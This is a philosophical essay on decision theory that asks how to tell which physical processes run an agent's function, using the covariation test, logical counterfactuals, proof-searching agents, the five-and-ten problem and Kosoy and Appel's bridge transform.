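It helps to separate three claims. Suppose the agent in fact turns left.

| Claim | Is it true? | Result of the covariation test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that she turns right would change her estimate of Bruno's orbit. | Yes | Bruno passes. |
| If her function had returned "right", Bruno would have been moving the other way. | No | Bruno fails. |
| If her function had returned "right", the predictor would have named a different asteroid or given a different rule. | Yes, if it chose them to fit her | The announcement passes, but Bruno still fails. |

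The first claim is about evidence and the other two are about counterfactuals. Everyday conditionals show the same difference. *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, revised 2025), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, repeats a well-known pair of examples. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody shot him, but they can still reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Similarly, the agent can accept "If I turn right, Bruno is moving away" and reject "If I had turned right, Bruno would have been moving away".

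The second and third claims are easy to confuse because "the asteroid" can be a name or a description. According to *Rigid Designators*, another entry in the encyclopedia, Saul Kripke held that the name "Hesperus" refers to Venus in every possible world where Venus exists. But "the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" could have described Mars if dust had obscured Venus. Similarly, "the asteroid that the predictor names" could have described another asteroid, moving in another direction, without any change in Bruno's path. If P in the covariation test stands for this description, P passes, but we haven't found a single physical process that would have behaved differently.

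The distinction can matter a great deal to the agent. Suppose the predictor says that Bruno will hit a town if she turns left and miss it if she turns right, and turning right costs her a dollar. Learning that she turns right would be wonderful news. But if her function had returned "right", the predictor would have told her about some other asteroid and Bruno would have been on the same course as before, so spending the dollar saves nobody. In the prisoner's dilemma, her payoff came from whichever box the predictor selected, so it was right to let the selection vary. Here, she cares about the fate of the town, which depends on Bruno.

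### A bet against keeping them apart

Demski has argued elsewhere that an agent can lose money by letting her counterfactual expectations differ from her evidential ones. His argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Applied to the asteroid, it goes like this:

1. The agent will receive $100 if Bruno is moving towards the Sun. She thinks she is equally likely to turn left or right. Given that she turns left, she expects $100. But she thinks that turning left would make no difference to Bruno, so her counterfactual expectation for turning left is only $50.
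2. A bookmaker offers her a ticket for $2. If she turns left, the ticket pays her $50 if Bruno is moving towards the Sun and costs her $50 if it is moving away. If she turns right, it is void. She has a half chance of turning left, and in that case she is sure to win, so she values the ticket at $25 and buys it.
3. As she chooses which way to turn, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $1. She now evaluates her options counterfactually. If she turned left, she would be as likely to lose $50 as to win it, so the ticket is worth nothing. If she turned right, it would be void. She sells, and she is a dollar down whichever way she turns.

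Demski concludes that the two kinds of expectation should agree for any act the agent thinks she has some chance of performing. He grants that the argument doesn't apply to acts she already knows she won't perform, and he doesn't conclude that she should abandon counterfactuals.

If he is right, an undecided agent can't accept the first claim in the table and reject the second. Since she trusts the predictor, she can hardly reject the first, so she would have to treat Bruno as varying with her and pay the dollar to save the town. That seems a worse mistake than losing a dollar to a bookmaker. The trap also depends on her deciding about the turn and the ticket together. If she decided to turn left before she considered the offer, she would know that Bruno was moving towards the Sun and would keep a ticket worth $50.

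### Does any reading guarantee a copy?

Evidence alone doesn't guarantee a common cause. Philosophers have a similar principle for ordinary correlations. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* states it this way: if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. But Bruno's path and the agent's turn are not correlated in any lasting way. If the predictor used Bruno for a thousand people, half of whom turned left, it would have to give half of them one rule linking Bruno's path to their turn and the other half the opposite rule. The predictor's knowledge of each person can explain why each person's rule reliably fits.

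Even this doesn't always require a copy. Suppose the predictor looks at Bruno first. If Bruno is moving towards the Sun, it plays a loud noise on the agent's left, and otherwise it plays one on her right. She turns towards the noise, so Bruno's motion helps to cause her choice and the announced correspondence is true. The predictor only needs to know that people turn towards loud noises, which it could have learned from anyone.

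The third claim in the table is better because it requires the predictor to have responded to what her function returns. If the predictor did this by simulating her, the events that led to the announcement include a copy of her. If it did this by reading one decisive line of her code, most people would say those events don't include a copy.

Demski could also keep his principle by adjusting what counts as dependence, since he pointed out that he had not committed himself to any particular account of it. If something seems to depend on the agent but clearly has no copy of her behind it, he can deny that it really depends on her, and he thought he was more willing to do this than Leong had realised. This would protect the principle from Bruno, but we would again be identifying the copies first and then working out what depends on the agent, as we did with the rock and the twin. Leong said he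 would be very surprised if dependence and being a copy coincided, because they seemed to him to be different types of thing.

### Links that depend on what the observer knows

Leong had a general explanation for cases like the box. In an earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, he argued that logical counterfactuals have more to do with the observer's knowledge than with the physical world. In the game, two players each choose A or B. Both get 10 points if they both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player is going to choose A. The second player hears either that both will make the same choice or that the first player will choose A.

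Either way, the second player chooses A, so both statements are true. The two cases differ physically only in what the second player hears. But she models the other player's move as varying with her own if she hears the first statement, and as fixed if she hears the second.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Leong supposed that each player hears a different statement. One player then sees herself as linked to the other, who sees no link. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use such links to identify instances, because whether two people compute the same function doesn't depend on what they have heard about each other.

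One commenter on the earlier post objected that guaranteeing matching choices changes the game, because it removes the outcomes in which the players differ. This seems right, but removing those outcomes doesn't explain why they can't happen. The first player might be the second player's twin, or a machine that always plays A. If the second player's function had returned B, the twin would have played B and the machine would still have played A, whatever the second player had heard. Leong's game therefore shows that evidential links depend on knowledge, but it doesn't rule out a further fact about what would have happened.

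Leong would reply that there is no such further fact. Once we specify exactly what happened, nothing else was possible, so alternatives can exist only in an incomplete description of the world. Another commenter answered that this assumes determinism, which armchair reasoning about decisions cannot establish.

Demski said he probably agreed about the role of knowledge. He thought it natural, for someone with a Bayesian background, that many things are subjective. But he didn't accept that considering a case where the agent has full knowledge is meaningless, and he asked why subjectivity should count against his view of copies. Leong answered that if links make things conscious, and links are relative to observers, then consciousness is relative too. One could avoid this by counting everything linked to a conscious being from any possible point of view as conscious, but that would include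 "a ridiculous number of things".

### Can a relative test define an instance?

A statement can depend on someone's knowledge and still be objectively true or false. Von Fintel (1998), in *Indicative Conditionals*, makes this point about an analysis on which a conditional's truth depends on what the speaker knows. Anyone can assess such a conditional, as long as they use that speaker's knowledge. We could similarly relativize the covariation test and say that a process is an instance of A relative to a particular observer's information. This would be a good definition, but of a relation between a process, a function and a body of information.

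An agent choosing an act may not mind, because she can use only her own information. But she can still be wrong. If her model has an arrow from her function to Bruno's orbit and the world has no such dependence, she will waste her dollar. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes the agent's subjective model in the causal diagram as a separate variable, and notes that Levinstein and Soares did not formally distinguish subjective from objective expectations.

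Relativity is harder to accept when the agent is wondering which observer she is. Demski suggested that it might matter less than it seems. One robot might give each of its copies a probability of being itself, while another gives each copy a degree of concern. If the calculations are the same, the robots run equivalent code and differ only in the programmer's comments. On this view, being an instance might be just a weight that an agent uses in her decisions, and weights can differ between agents. But someone who asks whether anyone is inside the box isn't asking for a weight, and the answer surely shouldn't change when a stranger hears that the box matches her.

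Perhaps we can combine what different observers know. *Indicative Conditionals* gives an example from Timothy Williamson where this works. Several warning lights at a nuclear plant are connected to a detector. If the detector is working, they are all red when the core is overheating and all green when it isn't. If it is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and says that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees a green light and says that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Neither has made a mistake, and someone who trusts them both can conclude that the detector is broken.

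The same method fails for the box. An observer who knows only that the box's answer matches the agent's thinks that the box's answer varies with the agent's, while one who knows only that the box always prints "true" thinks that it doesn't. An observer who knows both facts can work out that the agent will answer "true". For this observer, the evidential version of the test has no result, because they have already ruled out the agent answering "false".

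To get a result, we would have to remove some of this knowledge. Leong similarly thinks logical counterfactuals are about knowing what information to erase. The box fails the test if we erase the fact that it matches the agent, but passes if we instead erase the fact that it always prints "true". The first choice is plainly better, but we make it because we already know that the box isn't a copy.

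A real twin poses the opposite problem. An observer who knows exactly how the twin's brain works can calculate that she will cooperate, so her choice no longer varies with anything the observer might learn about the agent. To make the twin pass, we would have to erase the details of her brain while still keeping those of the box. We could decide which details to erase only if we already knew which of the two runs the agent's function.

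## A program that contains a disguised copy of the agent

In both the rock and box examples, the covariation test gave the right result only for someone who already knew which processes run the agent's function. Perhaps the test can only ever confirm instances already found in another way.

### The charge of circularity

The argument goes like this:

1. A process is an instance of A if and only if it would behave differently were A's output different. This is the covariation test.
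2. The things that would be different, were A's output different, are the things that subjunctively depend on that output.
3. A process subjunctively depends on A's output if and only if it computes A, or something that computes A affects it.
4. To compute A is to be an instance of A.
5. So a process is an instance of A if and only if it is an instance of A, or an instance of A affects it.

Nobody could find an instance by using line 5. Line 3 comes mostly from Yudkowsky and Soares, who introduce subjunctive dependence with an example of two systems that compute the same function. They also say that the scribe's writing depends on the calculator because she would write something different if its output were different. But that is the kind of counterfactual we are trying to explain, so the explanation is still circular.

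A definition can be hard to apply without being circular. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A medieval goldsmith couldn't count protons, but the definition would still have been correct, and better instruments eventually made it usable. If someone defines gold as whatever is made of gold, no instrument will ever make that definition usable. The objection to the covariation test is that it is circular in the same way, and this objection succeeds only if line 3 is the best account of dependence we can give. To answer it, we need a way to work out what would change without starting from a list of instances.

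Yudkowsky and Soares postpone this work by requiring a finished graph as an input. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why such a graph is hard to draw for updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that chooses whole policies. Whoever draws it must notice when two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one version is in a foreign programming language or someone has deliberately obscured it.

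Even a complete list of perfect copies wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the payoffs from the twins' case, cooperating is worth $800,000 on average and defecting $201,000. An agent who looked only for perfect copies would leave this opponent off the list and so defect.

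### Two places where the agent's choice matters

Suppose the whole world is a program U, which works out how much money the agent gets:

U() = (1,000,000 if B() = 1, otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A() = 2, otherwise 0).

A is the agent and returns 1 or 2. B is a program that someone wrote separately, with different variable names and its steps in a different order, but it is possible to prove that A and B return the same number. This is Newcomb's problem, with 1 for "one box", 2 for "both boxes" and B as the predictor. The four combinations would pay as follows:

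| A() | B() | U() |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 |

Only the first and last rows are consistent with the proof that A and B agree. But an agent that searches U for its own code finds A only in the second half of the formula. If it varies A there and holds B fixed, it compares rows with the same B, where returning 2 always pays $1,000 more. It therefore returns 2, B does too, and the agent gets $1,000.

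Vladimir Nesov used almost the same program in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). He also gave a version in which the agent's choice enters the world program through a labelled input. He thought the label made the problem harder, because the agent may consider only the effects of that input and overlook the prediction, which matters just as much. He recommended removing such labels and working out every dependence from scratch.

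In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a related temptation for people who write decision problems, which is to ask how different agents would do in them. A writer who asks this has already divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", and they call this division most of the work. U has two such holes, and the writer knows about the second only because she put B there.

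### Finding the copy by proof

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that can do this work for itself. It has the source code of the world and of itself. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", and then returns the a that goes with the largest u. With our program, the search goes like this:

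1. From the two pieces of code, the agent proves that A() = B().
2. Suppose A() = 1. Then B() = 1, so the first half of U is 1,000,000 and the second half is 0. Therefore, if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000.
3. Suppose A() = 2. Then B() = 2, so the first half is 0 and the second half is 1,000. Therefore, if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000.
4. The first amount is larger, so the agent returns 1.

The agent was never told that B was a copy. Its search found the equation in the first step as it would any other theorem, and the agent can use the equation without having a concept of a copy. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a general search for proofs "obviates the need to identify the agent in the environment".

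This suggests a replacement for line 3 of the circular argument. Let P depend on A if the agent can prove that P does one thing if A() = 1 and a different thing if A() = 2. B passes this version of the test. A coin in someone's pocket fails, because the agent can prove only that the coin stays the same. Traces still pass, including the total that U pays out, but we no longer need a list of instances to apply the test.

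If the world program describes a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and some of those cells form a computer running B, there may be a theorem that a certain cell is on at a certain step if and only if A() = 1. That theorem connects a physical state to the function directly, so we don't need a mapping either, although finding the theorem could take an enormous amount of time. If A and B always agree but no proof of this exists, the agent will miss the copy.

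The agent can reason from both assumptions, even though one of them is false, because it can't prove which one is false while it is choosing. Slepnev explained why. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from A() = 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it could also prove that returning 2 pays ten million dollars. It would then return 2 after proving that it wouldn't, which can't happen if its axioms are sound.

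### The agent that takes five dollars

This protection depends on how the agent uses the proofs it finds. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, receives the amount on the bill it takes, and wants as much money as possible. Their agent looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to x dollars and taking $10 leads to y dollars, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

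The agent should take $10, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes $5, because 5 is more than 0.
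2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true whatever comes after "then".
4. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes $5.

The agent turns down $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, but this is true only because the agent turns it down. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since every step of the reasoning is valid.

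They also consider an agent that searches for a proof that one action is better than the other, checking the shortest proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds. It takes the $10 here because the correct proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

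### When everything passes

The same rule of logic is an even bigger problem for the covariation test. Suppose U has finished running and we know that A() = 1. We can prove that if A() = 2, then B() = 2. We can also prove that if A() = 2, then the rock on the windowsill is made of ice, and that if A() = 2, then the rock is unchanged. If an instance is anything that provably behaves differently when A() = 2, then the rock is an instance, and so is everything else. Putnam reached a similar result using an elaborate mapping, but this proof takes only one line.

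The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't help. On that account, "if this had happened, that would have happened" is true when the second part holds in the closest possible worlds where the first part holds. A false equation is true in no possible world, so a conditional with one as its first part is vacuously true, whatever its second part is.

Slepnev warned that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent who used it on a different agent would fail badly. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program always returns "Low", and the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Suppose we use a proof-searching procedure to find the program's best option. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't return "Med", so it can prove that if the program returns "Med", the outcome is worth 3. It may therefore recommend Med over High.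 Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

True conditionals can still lead an agent to a bad choice. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. A bad adviser tells the agent that action 1 would pay 1 and action 2 would pay 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This makes both conditionals true, the first because its "if" clause is false.

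One might hope to avoid false assumptions by editing programs instead. The forum post *decisions with non logical counterfactuals request for input* starts from the worry that an FDT agent that knows its own code could derive a contradiction from the outputs it has to imagine. Its readers discussed replacing A with a constant wherever it occurs in a program and seeing what the edited program returns. To catch B, we must be allowed to rewrite the program first, so that the disguised copy appears as A. But suppose A() = 1, and a program R returns the rock's temperature, 20 degrees. R is equivalent to

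R() + 5 × (A() − 1),

because the second part is 0. If we replace A with 2 in this version, the rock warms up to 25 degrees.

We could replace only the parts of a program that are provably equivalent to A. The rock then correctly fails and B correctly passes, but we now have to say what the parts of the world are. One reader asked what would count as a part if the world were a grid of cells, some of which formed computers running their own programs. We would have to find the instances before making the edit, which brings back line 3 of the circular argument.

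### Is the difficulty technical?

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the closest world with false arithmetic would contain no atoms or would make every mathematical statement true. These are the two ways the test can fail. If every statement is true, everything passes the test. If the world has no atoms, it has no money, so an agent that expects to return 2 would compare $1,000 with a worthless world and keep returning 2, like the agent that takes five dollars.

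Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", partly because people handle it fairly well in ordinary life. They can notice that someone is predicting them and think about how their actions affect the prediction. This shows that the reasoning is possible, but not that anyone could use such counterfactuals to find predictors, because a person who reasons this way has usually recognised the predictor first. Their comparison with mathematicians who reason about unproved conjectures is better, because it doesn't require a list. But the method is much like the proof-searching agent's, and it doesn't work for anyone who already knows the answer.

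They also considered a variant, FDT′, which doesn't require reasoning about a false equation. An FDT′ agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with a different function, then imitates the best function it can find. They rejected this variant because Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent's actual function returns. In U, replacing A with a program that returns 1 doesn't change B, which still computes the old function. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine that B changes too, and it needs a reason to pick out B.

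Demski replied to MacAskill that CDT also takes its causal structure as given. He also argued that physics is mathematics, so even "what if I pushed this button?" is ultimately a question about false mathematics, though he admitted that this was far from obvious. A commenter answered that we can describe a physical system by its state and the laws that govern how the state changes. To ask what would happen if the state suddenly changed, we put in the new state and apply the same laws. This answer seems right, because the sudden change doesn't require any false arithmetic, even though it may break a physical law.

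Soares and Fallenstein make a stronger case that CDT has a similar problem. A causal graph needs a single node for the agent's action, but a detailed description of the world contains only transistors or neurons. If the agent runs on several machines at once, it isn't clear which of their states make up its action. So a causal decision theorist also has to find the agent in the world, though only once. She can also use Pearl's methods for discovering causes by experiment, while no equivalent methods exist yet for subjunctive dependence.

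### Accounts that need someone to supply the link

Philosophers have proposed several theories on which counterpossibles aren't all true, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent example. Kocurek surveys three families of these theories and argues that FDT's problem is solvable, though he leaves open which solution is best. We can test whether any of them answers the charge of circularity by asking how it would establish that B changes along with A.

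The first family adds impossible worlds to the standard account and ranks them by closeness. Suppose that in fact A() = 1. In one impossible world, A and B both return 2. In another, A returns 2 and B still returns 1. The first world preserves the theorem that A and B agree, but both programs return something other than what their code computes, while in the second world only A does. Someone who counts such violations will rank the second world closer, and B will fail the test. We prefer the first world because we already think of A and B as computing the same function.

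The second family adds nodes for mathematical facts to causal graphs. If an arrow runs from A's output to B's, changing A's output changes B's, but somebody has to draw the arrow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning among several agents that has the same limitation. Classical game theory holds the other players' strategies fixed to test whether one player could do better. The 2025 theory drops this assumption for agents whose policies may be functionally related, so mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium. But it encodes the relations between the agents explicitly and relies on a commonly agreed method for evaluating counterfactuals. This is reasonable for judging whether behaviour is stable, but the theory doesn't discover the relations.

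Kocurek is most sympathetic to the third family, which treats a counterpossible as a change in what words mean. To suppose that A() = 2 is to consider an interpretation on which "A" stands for a function that does return 2. This removes the need for impossible worlds. It also helps with Schwarz's worry that probabilities might stop adding up in a world where contradictory statements are both true. Kocurek can answer that the agent's word "not" changes its meaning while the theorist's stays the same. But we still have to decide whether to reinterpret "B" when we reinterpret "A". Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable and grants that in a sense the problem remains. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn which rankings or graphs earn them the most. People would then not have to draw the arrows, but a link can earn an agent money even if it doesn't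 lead to a copy.

Jessica Taylor proposed two alternatives to logical counterfactuals. In the one she came to prefer, if a robot has read its source code and returned X, we imagine it returning Y by supposing that it had different code, and so read something different, rather than that the same code returned Y. This scenario is possible, and spurious proofs do no harm in it, because a proof about the old code doesn't show what the new code would do. Leong likewise prefers counterfactuals that never assume a function returns something it doesn't.

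U has the same problem here as with the twin on a distant planet. If someone wrote B independently of A, B's code would not have to change if A's output were different, so B fails the test even though it provably agrees with A. We could add a rule that everything equivalent to A changes with it, but FDT′ needed that same step.

A commenter raised another problem. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and learned to take $10. A world in which its code makes it take $5, despite all that experience, could be very different from ours. Perhaps such problems are rare there and the other bill is usually worth $100. The agent might then take the $5 bill to be the kind of agent that lives in the better world. Taylor replied that a program built to maximise money but taking the smaller bill is even stranger to imagine. That may be true, but an agent that reasons from the less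 strange world could still choose badly.

### Searching from the best outcome down

In modal UDT, the agent still searches for proofs but uses them differently. Modal UDT relies on provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. In this logic, an action counts as possible if the agent's axioms don't refute it. Demski offered modal UDT to MacAskill as a toy model in which a deterministic agent still has a well-defined set of possible worlds to choose from.

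Löb's theorem can show that two programs will cooperate even if neither checks whether the other's code matches its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code, including FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would lead each to find it and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

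A modal UDT agent starts with the best outcome it can describe. It checks each action in turn and takes the first one that it can prove leads to that outcome. If it can't prove this for any action, it moves on to the next-best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same procedure for ordinary arithmetic. They want to define the best choice rather than compute it, so they imagine a machine that can tell whether a proof exists at all, which no real computer can do.

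This solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to $10. Taking $5 leads to $5, so such a proof would also prove that the agent doesn't take $5. But if the agent found one, it would take $5, and its axioms would be inconsistent. So there is no such proof. The agent then looks for a proof that taking $10 leads to $10, finds one, and takes the $10.

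Suppose instead that the agent checks the $10 bill first and takes it at once. Its axioms are strong enough to follow this one step, so they prove that it doesn't take $5, and "it takes $5" then implies every statement. This doesn't harm the agent, which has good reason to take the $10 and couldn't get more. But the same axioms are useless for counting its copies, because every object, even a rock, would pass as an instance.

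With U, whether the rock passes the test depends on which payoff the agent's search starts with. If the agent starts at $1,001,000, the payoff in the row that can't happen, it finds no proof that any action leads there. Its axioms can't show that no such proof exists, because that would prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the agent will return 1. The assumption A() = 2 therefore keeps its ordinary consequences, and B passes while the rock fails. But if the agent starts at $1,000,000 and checks action 1 first, it returns 1 immediately, and the rock passes. Whether a rock is a copy of the agent should not depend on whether the agent's list of payoffs begins with an impossible one. Even in the first case, an outsider with stronger axioms could prove that A() = 1, and the rock would pass under those axioms.

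### Learning the link from experience

Proofs are of little use when the agent is only fairly sure that B agrees with A. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted, and improving them with more computing time. An agent could use it to estimate how likely B() = 1 is, given that A() = 1. If programs like B have agreed with programs like A in the past, the estimate will be high, and nobody has to supply a list of the agent's instances.

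However, Demski says that researchers have so far obtained only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional" from logical induction. This conditional describes what the agent should expect on learning its own output, so it is closer to EDT. An agent that used it to find its instances would count Bruno the asteroid, because the agent expects Bruno's orbit to match its choice.

The conditional probability is also undefined for any action the agent is certain it won't take. The probability of B given A() = 2 is the probability of both divided by the probability that A() = 2. If the agent is certain that A() = 2 is false, this is 0 divided by 0.

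Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible but can give a bad answer. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane if it did so. If this is its only reason for going left, it is making a mistake. Using the agent's expectations to look for its instances would lead to a related mistake, because anything the cosmic ray would also damage would count as an instance.

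The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and see what happens. But suppose it usually takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor can't foresee its random trials. Whenever it tries taking both boxes, it finds the million as well as the thousand. It learns that the forecast doesn't vary with its action, so the test misses the predictor even if the predictor models the agent's normal reasoning perfectly. One proposed improvement lets an early, cruder stage of the logical inductor decide when to run the trials, so that a predictor can foresee them.

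Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code won't hire someone who routinely steals. The covariation test depends on what would happen if the function itself returned something else, and random trials show only what follows from an unpredictable act.

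### Doing without a single right answer

Taylor's other alternative is that there is no fact about what would have happened, only facts about what the agent does and observes. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can work out what each one implies, as Slepnev's agent does. Afterwards, the implications of the actions it didn't take become vacuous. Taylor was dissatisfied with this view because one agent may have settled a question that is still open for another that has had less time to think, which makes it hard for either to assess the other's decisions. For the same reason, B would count as an instance of A while the agent deliberates, but an hour later the question would have no useful answer.

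In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski develops his comparison of counterfactuals with a Bayesian's probabilities. He suggests that people have looked too hard for one correct procedure, and should look instead for a few rules that separate rational counterfactual beliefs from irrational ones, like the rule that the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. (In 2019 he and Garrabrant had written that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", since intelligent agents do manage to make decisions somehow.)

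Demski applies this view to the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses with inconsistent axioms. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing ends in disaster. It would then refuse to cross, so if it crossed anyway, its axioms would have to be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing ends in disaster would therefore make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. So the agent doesn't cross, even though its axioms are consistent. Demski rejects the step from the proof to the refusal. He holds that an agent can prove that if it crosses, disaster follows, and still believe that crossing would go well, which leaves it free to cross.

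But an agent that can disregard a spurious proof in this way can also disregard a useful one. It might prove that if A() = 2 then B() = 2, and still believe that B would have returned 1. It would then take both boxes and get $1,000. Demski's betting argument rules out this combination as long as the agent thinks it might return either number, but by the same reasoning, Bruno would pass the test.

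## The bridge transform applied to a program with two possible outputs

An agent that searches for proofs or learns from experience forms some idea of what each of its possible outputs would lead to, but it still needs a rule for inferring from this which programs the world runs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published such a rule in late 2021, as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesian physicalism. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained informally that the universe runs a program if the scenarios in which the program has different outputs "look differently in the physical world". The rule is defined mathematically and is very nearly the covariation test, except that it applies to the universe as a whole and not to any single process.

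The theory is meant for an agent that knows its own source code but has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings. The agent describes the world from no particular point of view, as a physicist would, and then searches that description for its code. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program returns "raise the left hand" when given the input "red room", and then that it returns "raise the right hand" for the same input. If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

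### Programs, physics and sets of probabilities

Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all the ways the outputs of programs might turn out. Each member of Γ is a complete list that gives an output for every program under consideration. Only one list is correct, and the agent doesn't know which. (The lists even give outputs for programs that never stop. This does no harm, because no observation could contradict them.)

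Φ is the set of possible physical states of the universe, or of its possible histories. Each hypothesis can use its own Φ, so one might describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Suppose someone starts a program on a laptop to find out whether a certain 200-digit number is prime. The agent doesn't know the answer or what the screen will show, but it expects the two to match. This expectation is part of its joint belief.

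The belief is a set of probability distributions, so it can express Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without a definite probability. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about a coin allows every probability of heads from 0 to 1, which is different from believing that the coin is fair. It judges each possible act by the worst distribution in the set.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can be sure of learning only if its hypotheses include the truth, or something close to it, but an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can't simulate a predictor that simulates it. Kosoy gives this as a reason for using sets of distributions, which let an agent describe the parts of the world it understands and leave the rest open.

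Sets also make it simple for the agent to suppose that a program returns 0. It keeps only the distributions that give every other output a probability of zero. The joint belief already describes the physical world for each output, so the agent doesn't have to work out what would follow from a false equation.

### The condition

The bridge transform adds a third item, α, to the joint belief. This is the set of lists in Γ that the physical state does not rule out. If every list in α gives a program the same output, the physical state determines that output, and Kosoy and Appel call the program realized. If the lists disagree about the output, the program is at most partly realized.

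Let y be the correct list and x the physical state. A distribution over the combinations (y, α, x) belongs to the transform if it meets two requirements:

1. The correct list y is always in α, since the physical state can't rule out the truth.
2. Choose any rule s that replaces each list y with a list s(y). Apply it everywhere, without changing α or x. Discard the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. What remains must belong to the original joint belief.

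We may reassign the results of programs however we like, as long as we keep the facts that physics fixes. If the physical world leaves open whether the number is prime, then changing only the answer must give a situation that the agent already thought possible.

Because we discard some cases, the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1, so the theory allows partial distributions. In the examples here, a partial distribution belongs to a belief if some full distribution in that belief gives every outcome at least as much probability as the partial one does.

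Kosoy and Appel justify this definition mainly by its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the framework tentative and doubts that the second requirement is fully principled. The members of Γ are lists of outputs for separate programs, but s can shuffle whole lists without respecting that structure. This worry doesn't arise with one program, because each list then has a single entry.

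### A lamp, a rock and a calculator

Let P be a program that returns 0 or 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about which. It believes that the output is connected to a lamp as follows:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If P returns 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If P returns 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

We want the greatest probability that P is unrealized, meaning that α contains both 0 and 1.

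1. Suppose P returns 0. The lamp is then on with a probability of 0.9. Let u be the part of this 0.9 for which P is unrealized.
2. Change the output to 1 everywhere. The cases where α contains only 0 drop out. The part u remains, but now belongs to "P returns 1 and the lamp is on".
3. The agent's belief gives that combination a probability of at most 0.3, so u can't be more than 0.3.
4. When P returns 0, the lamp is off with a probability of 0.1. The belief allows up to 0.7 for "P returns 1 and the lamp is off", so P can be unrealized in all of this 0.1.
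5. The greatest probability that P is unrealized is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. We get the same answer if we start by supposing that P returns 1.

This 0.4 is the overlap between the two rows of probabilities. Statisticians measure how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the differences:

d = ½ × (|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6.

Kosoy and Appel proved that for any program with two possible outputs, if the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output,

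greatest probability that P is unrealized = 1 − d.

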